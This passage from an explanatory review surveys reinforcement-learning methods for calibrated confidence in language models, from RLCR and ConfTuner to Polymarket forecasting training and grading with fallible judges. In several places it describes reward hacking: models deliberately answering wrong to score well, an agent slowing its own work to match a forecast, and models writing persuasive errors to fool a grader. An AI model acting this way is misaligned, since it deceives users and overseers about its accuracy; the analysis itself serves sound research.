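The HotpotQA model of Damani and colleagues falls in between. Its Brier score was 0.37 with correctness-only training and 0.21 with RLCR, but always stating the base rate of 62% would have given 0.235. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering the average stated confidence. The RLCR model's skill relative to the base rate was about 11%, close to the 10% for Philadelphia's rain forecasts 36–48 hours ahead in the 1960s.

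The model's skill was about 23% and its AUROC was 0.80 on a test whose questions, like those in training, had paragraphs removed. Missing evidence is a clue that an answer may be wrong, so part of the model's success came from detecting those gaps.

Feedback improved human forecasters' reliability more readily than their resolution. Rewards seem to do more for language models, since AUROC also rose in every experiment in the table. But some of this rise may come from models reporting distinctions they could already make. The correctness-only HotpotQA model stated 100% confidence, yet the average probability of its answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence.

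That would fit Dickey's view that studying a forecasting record can't supply new knowledge about the weather. It doesn't explain the math results, where token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52 and RLCR reached 0.67.

### Questions unlike those in training

Weather forecasters practiced on the same kind of event they were scored on. But users ask a language model about almost anything, so its calibration has to hold on questions unlike those in its training. Damani and colleagues tested the model they trained on HotpotQA on six other sets of questions. The last column gives the Brier score for stating the same confidence on every question in a set, equal to the model's accuracy on that set.

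| Test | Accuracy | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
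| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on these tests as on HotpotQA, with an average AUROC of 0.68. But its average confidence changed far too little between tests. Inferred from the figures, it was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a rise of 15 points, while accuracy rose by 79. The correctness-only model was better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, but only because it always claims near-certainty and got about nine in ten answers right on that test.

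The RLCR model clearly beat the base rate only on TriviaQA. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows the base rate for a new kind of question in advance. But a developer could estimate it from a few hundred graded answers and then correct the stated confidence statistically. This would fix the overall level of confidence but leave the ranking of answers unchanged, so the model's good AUROC, which measures that ranking, is the more valuable result.

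Training on math transferred less well. On the four nonmathematical sets in the table, the HotpotQA model averaged an AUROC of 0.65, and the math-trained RLCR model averaged 0.60. Damani and colleagues noticed that a different math-trained version often worked out the right answer to a question on another subject but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding an instruction not to do this raised its accuracy on other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

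Wu and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested their math-trained Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers even where a model lacks knowledge. Training raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and cut its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. But it got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means its average confidence was still around 50%. They point out that Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar calibration error of 0.45. Gemini got 54.5% of the questions right, however, so its error came from stating near-certainty in its answers.

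ConfTuner's results also transferred in part. On four datasets Llama hadn't trained on, its average calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.13, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.66. Li and colleagues also asked the model for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, although they had trained it only on percentages. Across all five datasets, its AUROC was 0.65 with words and 0.67 with numbers, so it had learned more than a habit of writing certain numbers.

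### One reward or two

Researchers disagree about whether to train answers and confidence together. Damani and colleagues favor a joint reward. The alternative is to train for accuracy first and then reward only the stated confidence, which leaves the answers unchanged. To compare the two, Damani and colleagues adapted a method from *Rewarding Doubt*, a 2025 paper by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues. They started with the model already trained for correctness alone and applied a Brier reward only to its discussion of possible mistakes and its stated confidence.

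This separate training kept accuracy at 62.0% and reduced the calibration error to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53. RLCR achieved a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that joint training helps because each part of the reward reinforces the other. But they also say that after correctness-only training, a model's responses may vary too little for reinforcement learning to find better ones, which is a reason to doubt the comparison.

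A second model that judges the first model's answers is a stronger competitor to RLCR. On HotpotQA, such a judge had a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, nearly as good as RLCR. On math, its AUROC of 0.78 was clearly better than RLCR's 0.67. But on other subjects the judges' AUROCs fell to 0.58 and 0.55, below RLCR's 0.68 and 0.60.

The other two studies found much the same. Lee and Lee trained a separate judge for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge's AUROC was 0.72 on math but 0.51 elsewhere, no better than chance. Wu and colleagues took confidence estimates from the critic, the network that predicts the reward during PPO training. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic did worse than stated confidence, with an error of 0.67 compared with 0.46.

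The main argument for training correctness and confidence separately is that a joint reward may reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues and Lee and Lee made eight comparisons between them on the kind of question used in training, and RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training in all eight. In seven, the loss was about 2 percentage points or less, and none of these is convincing by itself. The eighth was a 7.4-point loss for Llama-8B, averaged over five tests. Five of those points come from one test of 40 problems, of which the correctness-only model solved 28 and the RLCR model 18. Wu and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy with the joint reward.

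A small loss of accuracy is therefore likely but not certain. For a product that answers one known kind of question, a separate judge is a good choice, because it performs well on familiar questions and can't make the answers worse. For a general assistant, the evidence favors joint training, because the confidence it produces tracks accuracy better on unfamiliar questions.

### Several answers with probabilities

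A single confidence score doesn't show how likely the other possible answers are. If a model gives pneumonia a 40% chance, the other 60% could be one serious disease or twenty unlikely ones. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't reliably show how that 60% is divided. When Damani and colleagues collected conflicting answers to the same question on unfamiliar tests, the confidences often added up to more than 100%.

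In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response, each with a probability. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three probabilities. The table compares the first of the three answers with the answer from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

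| Task | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, first of three | ECE, one answer | ECE, first of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Short computer programs | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The diagnosis results are very well calibrated, but the dataset counts any condition that is plausible given the symptoms as right. The 40% for tuberculosis is therefore the chance that tuberculosis is on the dataset's list of plausible conditions, which can be much higher than the chance that the patient has it.

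On HotpotQA, asking the model for three answers made calibration worse. The three included the right answer only 27% of the time, so their probabilities should have added up to about 27% on average. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make them add up to 100% instead, even after training. A weather forecaster can divide 100% among every possible temperature range because one of them must occur, but a model that lists three answers has to leave some probability for the chance that all three are wrong.

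### Small models and short answers

None of these experiments trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B suggests that stronger models may learn more from the same reward, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Wu and colleagues work at ByteDance, a large AI developer, but they too trained only a small model. For comparison, they asked leading models from 2025 to state their confidence on BeyondAIME. GPT-5 and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but the other leading models' accuracy hardly varied with their stated confidence. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.71. The trained 4-billion-parameter model had a similar error of 0.18 and a much higher AUROC of 0.90, though it solved only 40% of the problems, compared with 68% for GPT-5. The comparison doesn't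 show whether OpenAI trained its models to state accurate confidence or whether they acquired the ability another way.

Most of the answers were a name, a number or a few words. A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others, so one number can't describe it well. Wu and colleagues also trained their model to give a confidence for each step of a math solution. They had no grades for the steps during training, so they took the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the final answer and based the reward on it. In a test where GPT-5 graded the individual steps, the AUROC for steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the calibration error was still 0.26.

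Automatic grading is a further limit, because an answer on HotpotQA counts as right only if it matches the stored text. For a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the stored answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model of Damani and colleagues answered "French" with 40% confidence, which is an error under exact matching.

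## Training on real events whose outcomes come late

In the experiments so far, every question came with a stored answer, so the reward arrived within seconds. A forecast for next winter can't be scored until the winter is over. Meteorologists face this delay with their seasonal outlooks, which have been much less well calibrated than their forecasts of the next day's rain.

### Seasonal outlooks

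From December 1994, the US Climate Prediction Center issued forecasts each month for coming three-month seasons. They gave the probabilities that a season would be cool, near normal or warm, and that it would be dry, near normal or wet. Each category covered a third of the seasons from 1961 to 1990, so each had a base rate of 33%. The most distant season ended more than 15 months after the forecast. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) compared the first four years of forecasts with the weather that followed. The table covers temperature forecasts made half a month ahead and precipitation forecasts made up to two and a half months ahead.

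| Outcome | Average stated chance | How often it happened | Rise in frequency per 10-point rise in stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 32% | 25% | 10 points |
| Warm | 35% | 49% | 19 points |
| Dry | 33% | 24% | 4 points |
| Wet | 34% | 47% | 8 points |

The outlooks were too cool and too dry, apparently because 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than the 30 years that supplied the base rates. The last column shows how much more common a type of season became when forecasters raised its stated chance by 10 points, so the ideal value is 10 points. Warm seasons became 19 points more common, which means the forecasters were too timid about them. They were overconfident about dry seasons, and in outlooks made more than about three months ahead, dry seasons became less common as the stated chance rose.

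Wilks' data contain far fewer independent outcomes than forecasts. The center issued forecasts for 102 areas at 14 ranges each month, but a map of the country usually had three or fewer major features, and four years contain only 16 separate seasons. If the whole country had warmed or cooled together, the standard error over 16 seasons would be 12 percentage points, and even the excess of warm seasons would be only 1.3 standard errors. Regions differ, so the real evidence was stronger, but forecasters who relied on their own record would still have needed years to notice the problem.

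Slow feedback doesn't always lead to poor calibration. Wilks notes that the center's outlooks from before 1994 were well calibrated, but they used a much narrower range of probabilities. Forecasts that stay close to the base rate will be roughly calibrated as long as the base rate doesn't change.

### Using old questions to avoid the wait

Language models that forecast elections, prices or product launches are the closest counterpart to weather forecasters. Their developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened but that the model doesn't know about. If a model's training text ends in July, its developer can ask it the following spring about an event in December, let it read only news from before a chosen date in November, and score its probability immediately.

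Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where contracts pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the traders' probability for the event. For each question, the researchers picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability and received the negative of its Brier score as a reward. A response without a readable probability received −1. The researchers later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes.

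Models trained with the Brier score alone to state confidence in their own answers learned to fail on purpose. The score is safe to use alone for real events, such as whether Apple launches a phone, because the model can't influence the outcome.

Developers can also train on events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and rewards them when the events resolve. If every question took 30 days to resolve, about 2,000 outcomes would arrive each day after the first month, with about 60,000 forecasts pending at any time. The drawback is that each reward would apply to a forecast made by a month-old version of the model.

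### What the training achieved

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 1,265 later questions. Always saying 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with GRPO, without the division that distorts proper scores | 0.192 | 0.054 |
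| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap in Brier score between the model and the market. Most of this gain probably came from better resolution. If the calibration gaps were about the same size at every confidence level, miscalibration added roughly 0.008 to the Brier score before training and 0.004 afterward, so better calibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement.

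The researchers also simulated betting one share on every question, for the event when the model's probability was above the market price and against it when the probability was below. These bets made $52 with the trained model's probabilities and $39 with o1's. If the questions were independent, luck alone would move each total by about $14 (one standard error), so both models' forecasts probably contained some information that the prices lacked. The $13 difference is weak evidence that the trained model's forecasts were better than o1's.

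In the strongest successor, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model finds its own evidence. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model made 3,965 forecasts, covering each event on several dates and searching a news archive that ended on the forecast date. They tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score here is in Brier's original form, which runs from 0 to 2.

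| Forecaster | Most likely outcome correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Before training, the model picked the right outcome almost twice as often as chance, yet its Brier score was barely better than if it had given every outcome the same probability. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Replacing the untrained model's articles with ones the trained model had found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. The model had therefore mainly learned to turn evidence into probabilities. It remained behind the market,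 which on a typical question gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability that the model did, down from about 2.1 times before training.

Other results are less impressive. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search, using 2,113 questions, and reported that it beat every leading model they tested. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. But its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and both are worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. The test was hard because the researchers had left out questions whose market prices implied a nearly certain outcome, but market prices still scored 0.189 on the remaining questions. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) found that rewarding forecasts against actual outcomes failed when a model had to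 state, during a game, a football team's chance of winning.

A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), recommends comparing this kind of training with a separate statistical correction, using the same model, data and computing budget. This would show how much of the improved calibration a developer could get from the correction without paying for the training.

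Training models to forecast may also make them more reliable on ordinary facts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on questions made from daily news improved its calibration and reduced its false answers on SimpleQA, a test that involves no forecasting. But when Ye and colleagues applied the same method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model's Brier score improved on one forecasting test and got worse on another.

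### When later information leaks in

A question about a past event is a fair test only if the model can't find out what happened. The outcome may be in the model's training text, or a search may return an article with the wrong date or a page updated since the event. A model rewarded under these conditions learns to trust any page that seems to state the outcome. When it later forecasts real future events, it will be overconfident, because such pages then contain only predictions.

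Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on forecasts dated after the last outcome in the training set. They also used another model to remove test questions whose headlines revealed too much. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, discarded pages dated after the forecast, and used a language model to check whether each remaining result gave away the outcome.

Filters can also remove evidence the model should have seen. In one of Afifi and colleagues' examples, the model had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and one search returned an article from August 2024. The model ended up considering what Trump might do if he won the 2024 election. It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast received a good Brier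 score of 0.04. A reward based on outcomes treats this lucky forecast the same as a well-informed forecast of 20%, although luck should average out over many questions.

### Many questions about few events

One event can settle many questions. One question in Turtel and colleagues' test is whether the highest temperature in London on a certain day would be 37–38°F. If a test also has questions about 39–40°F and 41–42°F, the same thermometer reading settles all three.

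Consider 1,000 forecasts of 70%, made up of 20 questions on each of 50 events. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two questions about the same event, and assume that different events are independent. The number of independent questions that would give equally precise results is

1,000 ÷ (1 + 19r)

The 19 is the number of other questions that share each question's event.

| Correlation within an event | Equivalent independent questions | Standard error | Frequencies that fit perfect calibration |
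|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67–73% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 2.5 points | 65–75% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 4.7 points | 61–79% |
| 1 | 50 | 6.5 points | 57–83% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions are only as informative as 95 independent ones. A developer who wants a more precise test needs more events, because adding questions about the same 50 barely helps. Ten thousand questions on those events would be as informative as about 99.5 independent ones, and no number of questions could bring the total above 100.

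Ye and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. They repeatedly draw random samples of events, keeping all the forecasts for each event together, and measure how much the average score varies. The trained model's 95% interval is 0.574 to 0.677. That interval may still be too narrow, because a war or a recession can affect many events at once.

Dependent questions can still help training. Forecasts of one event on four dates share a single outcome, but the model sees different evidence each time. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event instead of one, with the same events, improved the Brier score by 0.042. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. But one upset can teach the model the wrong lesson many times. If an unpopular candidate wins and 20 questions depend on the result, the model gets 20 penalties for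 what may have been a reasonable forecast.

### Questions that resolve soon, in a changing world

Developers can train only on questions that have resolved, and this can bias what the model learns. For example, a developer might open 100 questions in January of the form "Will this happen by December 31?", where 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 questions will have resolved, all with the answer yes, because a "no" becomes final only in December. A model trained on those 15 would learn that such events always happen, when the true rate is 30%.

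Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. This removes the bias toward "yes" but still favors short-term questions and leaves out any that never resolve. Afifi and colleagues set their forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. Good calibration at that range is weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade, just as a good record of forecasting tomorrow's rain is weak evidence about forecasts for next winter.

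Base rates also change, as the seasonal outlooks showed. The base rate for forecasting questions depends partly on who writes them. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that 18.8% of comparable questions in an early 2025 tournament resolved "yes". Forecasting 18.8% for every question in the next tournament would have scored 22.3, on a logarithmic scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That score implies that about 23% of the new questions resolved "yes". The shift did little harm, since knowing the new rate would have added less than one point.

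In the same tournament, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved its score from 38.6 to 45.8 after training on about 10,000 questions, which put it slightly above the best general models in the comparison. A forecaster who knew only that most questions resolve "no" could have earned nearly half of that final score. If a user's questions resolve "yes" half the time, a model that has learned to lean toward "no" may give probabilities that are too low.

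### How AI forecasters compare with people

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between AI systems, which it calls bots, and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
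|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6 to 6 |

The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and the last one follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The teams tied in the summer. Individual professionals still had an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot. Choosing good bots also mattered, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

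Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. All 297 questions on which Metaculus scored bots in the spring resolved between January and May. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions and asks how quickly its performance declines on other kinds.

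These results are only indirect evidence for training with a scoring rule. According to Thinking Machines, the most successful tournament systems up to early 2026 combined general-purpose models with specialized research tools, and as far as it knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. The scores also depend on both calibration and resolution, so a tie doesn't show that bots and professionals are equally well calibrated.

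### Forecasts that alter their outcomes

A forecast of rain doesn't make it rain, but a forecast that a bank will fail can cause depositors to withdraw their money. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the chance of the event stays the same whatever the forecaster says. If stating q changes that chance to p(q), the expected score becomes

(q − p(q))² + p(q)(1 − p(q))

The first term still penalizes a mismatch between the forecast and the true chance. The second term was constant for rain, but now it depends on the forecast and is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. Since lower scores are still better, a forecaster can improve the score by choosing a forecast that makes the event more predictable.

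In this invented example, depositors read the forecast and react to it.

| Published chance that the bank fails | Chance after depositors react | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.010 |

Forecasts of 10% and 99% are both perfectly calibrated once published, so they look equally good on a reliability diagram. The 99% forecast gets the better Brier score, even though publishing it destroys the bank. The models that Tan and colleagues trained exploited the same scoring term by giving wrong answers on purpose, because answers sure to be wrong are easy to predict.

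A useful warning can worsen the forecaster's score by changing the outcome. If a health agency announces an 80% chance of an outbreak and the resulting vaccinations cut the chance to 20%, its expected Brier score is 0.52. If it keeps the forecast secret, the chance stays at 80% and the expected score is a better 0.16, so an agency that cared only about its score would not issue the warning.

Training on resolved questions avoids this problem, because nothing the model writes can change what has already happened. Live training also avoids it if nobody sees or acts on the forecasts before the events resolve. The risk arises when developers reward a model for forecasts that people or other programs act on, or when the model itself can affect the outcome. For example, an agent that forecasts a 95% chance of missing the deadline on a project it is working on can earn a good score by working slowly.

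## Questions whose true answer never arrives

An election forecast can be scored once the result is known, but much of what people ask language models can never be checked this way. Some questions have no agreed answer. If someone asks whether to move abroad for a job, no later event proves the advice right or wrong.

Other answers cost too much to check. An expert might need a week to verify a forty-page report or a claim in a research paper. A developer can still pay to have a random sample checked. Checking 200 claims marked 70% would measure how often such claims are true, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That sample is large enough to test calibration but may be too small for training, since even ConfTuner, a method that needs little data, trained on ten times as many questions.

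Sometimes people see the outcome only for the option they chose. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To get a fair record, it could lend to a random 2% of the applicants it would normally refuse and count each of them fifty times, though some of those loans would go bad.

Finally, some events are too rare for us to check their forecast probabilities by counting how often they happen. Suppose one model estimates the yearly chance that a dam fails at 1 in 100 and another estimates it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of a century without a failure is 37% if the first model is right and 90% if the second is, so a century without a failure favors the second model by a factor of only about 2.5.

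### What a fallible grader teaches

Developers who lack the true answer often have a person or another model judge the response. Tan and colleagues assume in their proofs that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. If the grader can be wrong, the same math applies, but a model now maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability that the grader will approve its answer, rather than the probability that the answer is correct.

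Let p be the chance that the answer is right, s the share of right answers that the grader passes, and w the share of wrong answers that it passes. The chance of approval is

p × s + (1 − p) × w

Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and the grader passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The chance of approval is (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.69, so training moves the model's stated confidence to 69%. If the model also learns to write wrong answers that pass 60% of the time, the chance of approval rises to (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.81, and its stated confidence rises to 81%, although its answers are still right 60% of the time.

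| Chance of being right | Best confidence if 30% of wrong answers pass | Best confidence if 60% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 30% | 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 69% | 81% |
| 90% | 89% | 92% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Confidence still rises with accuracy, but over a narrower range, and a model can state 60% confidence in a worthless answer. A reliability diagram drawn from the same grader's marks would show perfect calibration in both columns.

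The reward also encourages persuasive errors. Under Damani and colleagues' RLCR, a calibrated model's average reward is the square of its chance of approval, so raising that chance from 69% to 81% raises the reward from 0.48 to 0.66. The model may even gain by choosing a worse answer. An answer that is right 40% of the time, and is approved 80% of the time when wrong, has an 86% chance of approval and an average reward of 0.74.

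A developer who has measured the grader's error rates can reverse the formula. For the first grader, (0.69 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) recovers the true 60%. But if the model later learns to write more convincing errors, the same correction turns 81% into 78%, so the developer has to keep measuring the grader against answers that someone has checked properly.

Wrong answer keys can harm calibration more than accuracy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models' test accuracy stayed close to the level reached with clean data, and Qwen models still improved at math and science with 70% replaced. The study didn't train models to state their confidence. But with 30% of the answer key wrong,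 a model that was always right would be marked right only 70% of the time, and training it with a scoring rule would teach it to state 70% confidence.

### Grading long answers sentence by sentence

A long answer needs more than one confidence score and a grader that can judge its parts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two models, including Llama 3 8B, to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence about a person, place or other subject. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the model being trained read web pages on the subject and graded each sentence's factuality from 0 to 10. The reward was a version of the logarithmic score, with small bonuses for other qualities such as factual accuracy.

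A copy of the model can be a useful grader because it can read the web pages, while the writer has to rely on memory. For the tests, the researchers used a different grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also given evidence. The table shows the results for Llama when it scored the sentences of a fixed text. The rank correlation measures how well the order of Llama's scores matches the order of GPT-4o's grades, where 1 is a perfect match.

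| Test | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, trained | Rank correlation, untrained | Rank correlation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects from chatbot conversations | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Biographies | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| PopQA (people, cities, films) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

On the first test, the untrained model had a low calibration error but could barely tell good sentences from bad, like a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Training made it much better at telling them apart on all three tests. When the trained model wrote its own text, its calibration errors were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.05.

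These errors measure the gap between the model's scores and GPT-4o's grades. To check the grades, two people judged 312 sentences. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's grades, so GPT-4o ordered the sentences much as people did, but it may not have been equally strict. If it gave nearly every sentence one point too many, the correlation would hardly change, and a model that matched its grades would be about 10 points overconfident.

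The scores also mix two kinds of doubt. Under a logarithmic score with partial grades, the best confidence to state is the expected grade. A sentence that is certainly half right should therefore get a 5, and so should one that is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong.

The method needs pages that show whether a claim is true, so it suits biographies better than new research claims. Arguments are also difficult because their parts depend on one another. Wu and colleagues, who trained models' confidence in the steps of math solutions, point out that a step can correctly identify an earlier mistake and still make the solution look less likely to succeed. They avoided this problem by scoring only the steps of the final write-up, not the reasoning before it.

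### Agreement among a model's own answers

If no evidence is available, a developer can ask the model the same question again and treat the second answer as the truth. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a confidence score to records of whether a model's further answers match its first. This score predicts how often the model will agree with itself. It also tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, though the paper notes that self-agreement isn't a probability of being right.

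A model's answers can agree with each other much more often than they are right. In the main experiment of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of the cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did. A smaller check of newer models, with ten answers per question, found a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed 94% of the time on average, but its majority answer was right on only 58% of the questions.

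Some of this agreement depended on the order of the answer options rather than on the science. When the researchers reordered the four options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in only 35% of cases. For most of the models, agreement was a better guide to the correct answer on competition math, where answers run from 0 to 999, so two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance.

Developers have also used agreement as a training reward. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that this reward raises accuracy when the model starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025)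 shows that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

If the developer also scored stated confidence against the model's majority answer, the best-scoring confidence would approach 100% too. A scoring rule can't prevent this, because it would correctly reward the model for predicting its own vote.

Experiments support the theory. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition math and found that the model's answers came to agree with each other much faster when it was trained on majority votes than on true answers, but accuracy didn't keep up. Rahman and colleagues found that only models specialized in math improved when trained on majority votes. Another Qwen model improved at science at first, but collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output.

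Wrong votes don't always ruin training, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the effect depends on whether the reward errors across a whole batch of questions share a component. Errors that push the model in different directions can cancel. This helps less with stated confidence, because the errors mostly push it upward. When a wrong answer wins the vote, more wrong answers are marked right than right answers are marked wrong, so the net effect is to raise confidence.

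Teaching a model to write its self-agreement as a percentage can also fail simply because the confidence levels in the training examples vary too little. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 questions ten times each, getting 48% of them right every time and 36% wrong every time. Almost all the confidence levels in the training examples were high, so the model's best strategy was to write 95% whatever the question. The counts of right and wrong answers relied on known answers, so better labels alone would not have prevented the failure.

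### Logical consistency between probabilities

The St. Louis forecasters sometimes gave a lower chance of rain for the whole area than for one gauge inside it. Those two probabilities contradict each other whether or not it rained. A developer can look for similar contradictions in a model's probabilities when the outcomes are missing.

Suppose a model gives "rain" 70% and "no rain" 70% every day. If it rains on a share r of days, the two calibration errors are |0.7 − r| and |0.7 − (1 − r)|. Whatever r is, these add up to at least 0.4, so they average at least 0.2. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) works out such minimum errors for larger sets of related questions. Its main study tested four classifiers on one or two datasets each, and the seven resulting minimum errors ranged from 0.029 to 0.194.

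Contradictions have to be counted carefully, though, because a model can contradict itself and still be calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model always gives "rain" the correct 0% or 100% but gives "no rain" 50% every day. The two probabilities never add up to 100%, yet each set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated by itself.

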